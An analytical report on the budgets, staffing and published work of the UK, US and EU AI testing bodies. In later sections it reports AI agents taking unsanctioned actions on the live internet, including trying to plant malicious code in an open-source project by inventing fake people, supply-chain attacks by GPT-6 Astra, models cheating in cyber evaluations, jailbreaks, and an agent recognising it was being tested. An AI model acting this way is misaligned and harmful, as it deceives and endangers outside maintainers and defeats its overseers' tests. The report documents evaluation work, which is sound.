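### What a human study costs

In that trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples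 didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Other results suggest a smaller benefit. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and 21 of the 22 intermediate steps were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. The researchers' later analysis of all the tasks together suggests that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

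So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. With the true baseline, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

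The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 500 people would cost $6.2 million, though probably less in practice, because much of the money goes on setup. The trial cost less than LAB-Bench, but about nine-tenths as much as the EU AI Office's three-year contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A trial is also harder to repeat than a set of questions. Four people worked full-time on this one for over a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while the sessions were under way, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, the models tested were no longer the best available. METR's author suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and testing several models in each, with quicker tests at every release. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would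 add about $127,000 per model if 30 models came out that year.

### How much evaluator time each model gets

Testing many models quickly uses up a team's staff time. For example, a hypothetical team of 50 evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year has 2,300 person-weeks. If it tests 30 models a year in four risk areas, it can spend 2,300 ÷ (30 × 4), or about 19 person-weeks, on each risk area of each model. A team of ten could spend about four. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

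| Assumption | Person-weeks per model and area, 50 evaluators | 10 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight risk areas instead of four | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Ten models instead of 30 | 57.5 | 11.5 |
| 40% of working time goes on building shared tests | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| AI tools double each evaluator's output | 38.3 | 7.7 |

The number of models has the largest effect, and a testing body can partly control it. A team of ten that tests only the ten most capable models gets nearly 12 person-weeks for each area, more than half of what the team of 50 gets in the starting case, but it may overlook a danger in the other 20 models.

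The table overstates how much time the small team has for testing, because both teams need the same set of tests regardless of size. If building and maintaining tests takes two full-time people in each of the four areas, each team has eight fewer people to run them. That leaves the team of 50 with 42 people, or 16 person-weeks for each model and area, and the team of ten with two people, or less than one person-week. The larger team has five times the staff but 21 times the testing time. Small bodies can avoid some of the work of building and maintaining tests by borrowing them from larger ones.

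In the starting case, testing one model costs $0.7 million to $1.1 million. Four areas at about 19 person-weeks each take 77 person-weeks, which cost about $583,000 at the Institute for Progress's all-in figure of $350,000 a year per employee. Runs add $85,000 to $511,000. Unless the developer supplies computing for free, it costs between 15% and 88% as much as staff, well above the 8% share in the same think tank's model.

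### Where more money helps and where it doesn't

Money is most useful for running more attempts. A body that can afford 100 attempts instead of ten can run them at the same time on more machines, provided the developer's systems can handle the traffic. It can also buy larger token limits and pay people to provide baselines. All of these cost little compared with staff, so for a body that now makes five attempts with a low token limit, computing may well be the best use of an extra $100,000.

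METR puts the usual gap between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks. In a two-week window, testers can fit in at most four consecutive rounds of 72-hour attempts, which leaves two days for everything else. More machines would allow more attempts in each round, but they wouldn't make time for more rounds. Having so few rounds limits elicitation, because evaluators improve the set-up by studying one round before they start the next.

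The two-week window also limits how a testing body can use its staff. Fitting 77 person-weeks of work into it takes about 38 people working at once. A team of 50 could do that for one model, but not for two that arrive in the same fortnight. An eight-week laboratory trial won't fit in the window.

Longer studies can continue after release, as METR's author proposes, when the developer runs the model on its own machines and can tighten the safeguards if a study finds a danger. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so thorough testing has to come before release, and only the developer or a law can provide the time for it.

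Scarce skills are a less absolute limit. METR's author thinks that a shortage of talent, especially in organising complicated studies, holds back human trials more than cost does. By paying more, a testing body can hire a virologist or a skilled attacker from another employer within months, but this doesn't increase the total number of such experts, and training more takes years.

Finally, some tests depend on what the developer permits. The models in the biology trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the results would have reflected how often the models refused to answer as well as what they knew. Even a testing body with a large budget needs the developer to give it access to an unfiltered version of an unreleased model.

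## Do better-funded bodies test more deeply?

A larger budget seems to buy breadth more reliably than depth in any single test. The UK institute has the most money of the three main bodies, publishes the most tests and covers the most kinds of risk. But the US centre has done careful work with about a fifth as much money, and it stopped publishing in 2026 although its budget had not changed.

### What the three bodies published in 2025 and 2026

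By a rough count, the AI Security Institute published 33 posts in 2025 and 41 in the first ten months of 2026. About 25 of the 2026 posts report tests or experiments on AI models, and the rest mostly announce tools, grants and partnerships. At least ten models from American and Chinese developers appear in the titles and summaries from the two years.

In the same period, the US centre published five assessments of particular models, all made by Chinese companies. In 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models and, in November, Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the last jointly with the UK institute. These assessments include American models only for comparison. NIST's list of the centre's publications runs to mid-2026, but the most recent tests of unreleased American models on it date from late 2024, and were also done with the UK institute.

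The number of public reports is a poor measure of the EU AI Office's work, because the evaluations its contractors build are private to the Commission and their three-year contracts began only in 2026. The table lists the subjects of those contracts instead.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | At least ten, American and Chinese | Five assessments, all of Chinese models | Private |
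| Risk areas | Cyber, chemistry and biology, alignment, control, safeguards, persuasion, fraud | Cyber, safeguards, hijacking of agents, censorship, general ability | Chemical to nuclear risks, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, sociotechnical risks |
| Attempts | 5 per narrow cyber task, 10 per simulated network | 10 on the joint simulated network | Private |
| Token limits | 50 million to 100 million | 0.5 million to 1 million, weighted | Private |
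| Methods disclosed | Papers, technical reports and open-source tools | Settings, budgets and scoring in appendices | Outline in the tender |
| Published tests before release | An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K3, four days before the planned release of its weights | Private |

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the American centre to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out Trump's order of that month, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Testing inside the government continued. White House officials also had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

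The halt was not complete at first. The centre still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either, although the administration's AI Action Plan had asked for that research. By November the centre had stopped publishing altogether, according to the Associated Press.

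The testing bodies in both countries have done at least as much testing as their public reports show. The New York Times reported that the UK's AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In February 2026, for example, the institute estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it published the figure later. Nobody outside government can count the classified tests, so the actual gap between the two bodies could be smaller or larger than the published one.

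### How much room the tests gave the models

The American token limits look tiny next to the British ones, but the US centre counts tokens differently. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the limit for the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of data, is 1 million weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × all input

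Suppose an agent uses 50 million ordinary tokens. It writes 0.5 million and reads 49.5 million, of which only 1 million are new, because it keeps rereading the record of its own work. That comes to 1.72 million weighted tokens (0.5 for writing, 0.23 for new reading and 0.99 for rereading), so the agent would reach the American limit after about 29 million ordinary tokens. If the UK institute counts repeated reading, as its low cost per token suggests, its 50-million limit is less than twice as high in this example, rather than 50 times as high. The difference would be larger for an agent that writes more.

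The two bodies also got similar results when they tested the same two American models on different tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the British body's scores, and the GLM-5.2 report gives the American body's.

| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, expert-level narrow cyber tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| US, capture-the-flag tasks | 65.6% | 70.5% |
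| US, ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| UK, full attacks on a simulated network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The models are close on the first two lines, and the American margins of error are wide enough to explain the gap of about five points. They differ clearly on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created this test and anyone could use it, so the US centre got one of its most informative results without paying to design the test. Its 2026 results on a simulated network came from the joint test with the UK institute, which had already used the same network for other models.

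### UK tests beside the developers' own

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because both the UK institute and Anthropic tested it for cyber abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The New York Times. It published results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

| | UK institute's cyber evaluation | Anthropic's own testing |
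|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, cyber attacks |
| Methods | Narrow tasks and simulated networks | Automated tests, longer tasks, a staff survey, comparison with its own researchers |
| Other models | The same tests on several developers' models | Earlier Claude models and a general capability trend |
| Main limit | No active defenders | The developer judges its own product |

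Anthropic tested more broadly. It could ask its staff how much the model helped them and compare the model's work with that of its own researchers, which an outside body can't easily do whatever its budget. The institute, however, could compare Mythos Preview with rival models under the same conditions, and it had no commercial reason to make the model look impressive. That independence matters because sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts. The institute's results support a large part of Anthropic's claim. But its tests included no defenders, so they don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* also stresses this limit.

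OpenAI and the UK institute reached apparently opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra seriously misbehaved about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute built a different kind of simulation and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (corrupting software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

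Both findings can be true, because OpenAI measured how the model behaves in everyday work, while the institute looked for one dangerous behaviour in conditions that might bring it out. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, gives the exact counts: 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. A tester with 122 runs of such tasks would have only a 7% chance of seeing even one case from Astra. OpenAI can measure rare behaviour that a state body would usually miss, because it has far more computing power and can test on real internal tasks. The UK institute's best option is to design harder situations, which takes skill more than money.

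### US tests beside the developers' own

The US centre's testing of Chinese models compares well with what their developers reported. Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed GLM-5.2, published coding results but none for three of the areas the centre tested.

| Subject | US centre | Z.ai's published results |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | One public and one private benchmark | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
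| Cyber attacks | 41 software flaws and a set of capture-the-flag tasks | None |
| Hijacking of agents | 31 public attacks, plus an automated search for new ones | None |
| Safeguards | 30 malicious cyber requests, tried with 30 known jailbreaks, and a set of biology questions | None |

Z.ai may have tested these areas privately, or it may do less safety testing because it has far less money than Anthropic. Its total revenue in 2025 was $105 million, only about seven times the US centre's resources for 2026. On the centre's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had compared GLM-5.2 with two newer models.

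The centre found the same kind of overstatement at DeepSeek. The company's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on a public set of science questions but by 34 on the private coding benchmark. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and choose which results to report. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores. But the private benchmark was harder, so part of the larger gap probably reflects real differences in ability rather than earlier exposure to the questions.

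The GLM-5.2 work had clear limits. The centre left the model's trained-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. The biology test measured whether the model answered in detail, but not whether the answers were right. The centre's GLM-5.2 report gives the token formula, the software, the chips and the settings, so NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* seems too harsh, at least for this report, when it says the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models.

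### Does money explain the differences?

Money explains the breadth of testing well. The UK institute, with over 100 technical staff, can keep separate teams for persuasion, fraud, alignment and control, while a body with 20 to 30 people can't. Money is less good at explaining the choice of models. The centre had what it needed to write a full report on an American model, since it ran Mythos Preview and other American models with some safeguards switched off, which takes special access from the developers. Its mandate, which stresses foreign systems, probably better explains why it published such reports only on Chinese models.

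The halt is even harder to explain by money, since the centre's budget did not fall in 2026. Leadership turnover may have contributed. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led the centre for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. But the centre published two of its reports while Fall was in charge and a third within days of his resignation. The UK institute kept publishing in 2026 with only an interim director. Orders from the White House fit the timing better than budget or turnover.

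The UK and US bodies both date from November 2023 (for the US one, see Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), so age explains little of the difference between them. In May 2024 the UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers, but it had already tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and for weak safeguards. Those models were easier to test than today's, so a team of that size would now achieve less.

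Three bodies are too few to show whether more funding leads to deeper testing, especially since they also differ in mandate, access and political control. But the American halt shows that a steady budget doesn't guarantee public results.

### The case that the ratio matters little

A testing body does not need to spend as much as the developers it tests, because most of a frontier developer's spending goes on training models and serving customers, and a state body has to do neither. The Associated Press gives the example of the US road-safety regulator, which drives cars into walls without spending what carmakers spend on designing them. Unlike a crash-test wall, which works for every car, AI tests become less useful as models improve. There is also still no standard test for how safely an agent acts. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only whether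 an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

Governments also have current intelligence on threats, which developers can't buy, though they can hire former officials. The UK institute has recruited from the intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats, so it can compare the help a model offers with what real attackers lack.

Small teams can find serious problems quickly. The UK institute told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips after about six hours of work.

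The most striking example is a July 2026 test in which the institute ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

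| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5, even in this test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. But the institute needed very few runs to learn that the behaviour was possible. Even at $500 a run, many times the cost of its narrow cyber tests, computing for the whole test would have cost $61,000, less than 0.1% of the institute's yearly budget.

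The finding was partly an accident. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Willison (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general monitoring of network traffic. Live monitoring of the test itself could have caught it sooner.

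This case is therefore evidence for both answers. A modest set of runs exposed a new danger, but the institute lacked a safeguard that it is now adding at some cost. With more money, it might have added that safeguard earlier, although OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents with much larger budgets.

### Why a small budget still limits testing

New models arrive faster than a small body can report on them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. By then GLM-5.2 was no longer the best model of its kind, because on 16 July Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which did better on the same cyber tests.

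Elicitation also adds to the cost of testing, and it takes more work as models improve. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had published. A tester without such advice has to find the best prompt by experiment.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more effort than showing that it has one, and the joint test of Kimi K3 shows how easily a tester can miss an ability. NIST reported that the model completed the simulated network attack once in 10 attempts. If the two institutes had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing that success and reporting that Kimi K3 couldn't do it. The model also failed to gain full control of the target on all 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models managed it on about 20. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was less capable than those models, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker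 with better tools would also fail.

Small bodies also depend more on help from developers. Companies decide which models outsiders see and for how long, and they can end the arrangement. A body that can't pay for its own computing or specialists has more to lose if a developer takes offence at a critical report. There is little sign so far that this risk has deterred Britain's institute, which published unwelcome findings on both Mythos 5 and Astra. But it has a larger budget than any of its counterparts, so it is weak evidence of how a poorer body would behave.

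### What can replace money

A testing body with legal powers can obtain information that money can't buy. Developers don't tell the UK institute's researchers how they train their top models, but the European Commission can demand this information, which could show, for example, whether a model had seen the test questions during training. Staff still have to read and question what the company sends, and the EU's safety unit has only about 40 people. A government can also use its powers before it has enough evidence. In June the US government blocked two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds, then said the company had dealt with its concerns. Officials had told the centre that same month to stop publishing, so outsiders had little evidence to judge either decision.

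Shared tools are probably the cheapest substitute. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and the US centre used it in 2026 to run its agents and rebuild ExploitBench, so British taxpayers in effect paid for part of the American tests. The institute has since released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did, and a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. Testing bodies still need skilled staff, however, and two that use the same basic agent may underestimate a model in the same way. Shared tools also do not guarantee equal results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the US centre's report and 24% in the joint report published six days later, with no explanation for the difference.

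Secondments can bring in scarce experts within weeks. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange staff and test models together. But a secondment only moves an expert from one team to another, and the home organisation can ask for the person back. Experts from developers are the most useful, but also the most exposed to politics. Burns, for instance, lost his post amid the administration's dispute with his former employer.

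Free access to models saves testers the developer's usual charges and can include versions without filters. The UK institute says it has priority access to top models. But the developer sets the terms, and the tested version may differ from the one customers get. Testers can work with open-weight models free of those terms only after the weights are released. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of their cyber tests.

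AI systems can already do some of an evaluator's work. The US centre has a system that searches for new ways to hijack each agent, and the UK institute used automated scanning to review the 122 transcripts before experts read the important parts. Automation helps less when the tested model cheats, because an automated grader may accept the false result. The UK institute found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. Models can also work out a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 the institute put an agent in a sealed environment, and despite countermeasures the agent identified the organisation by name and one of its operators. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, and repeating the test thousands of times would not correct that error.
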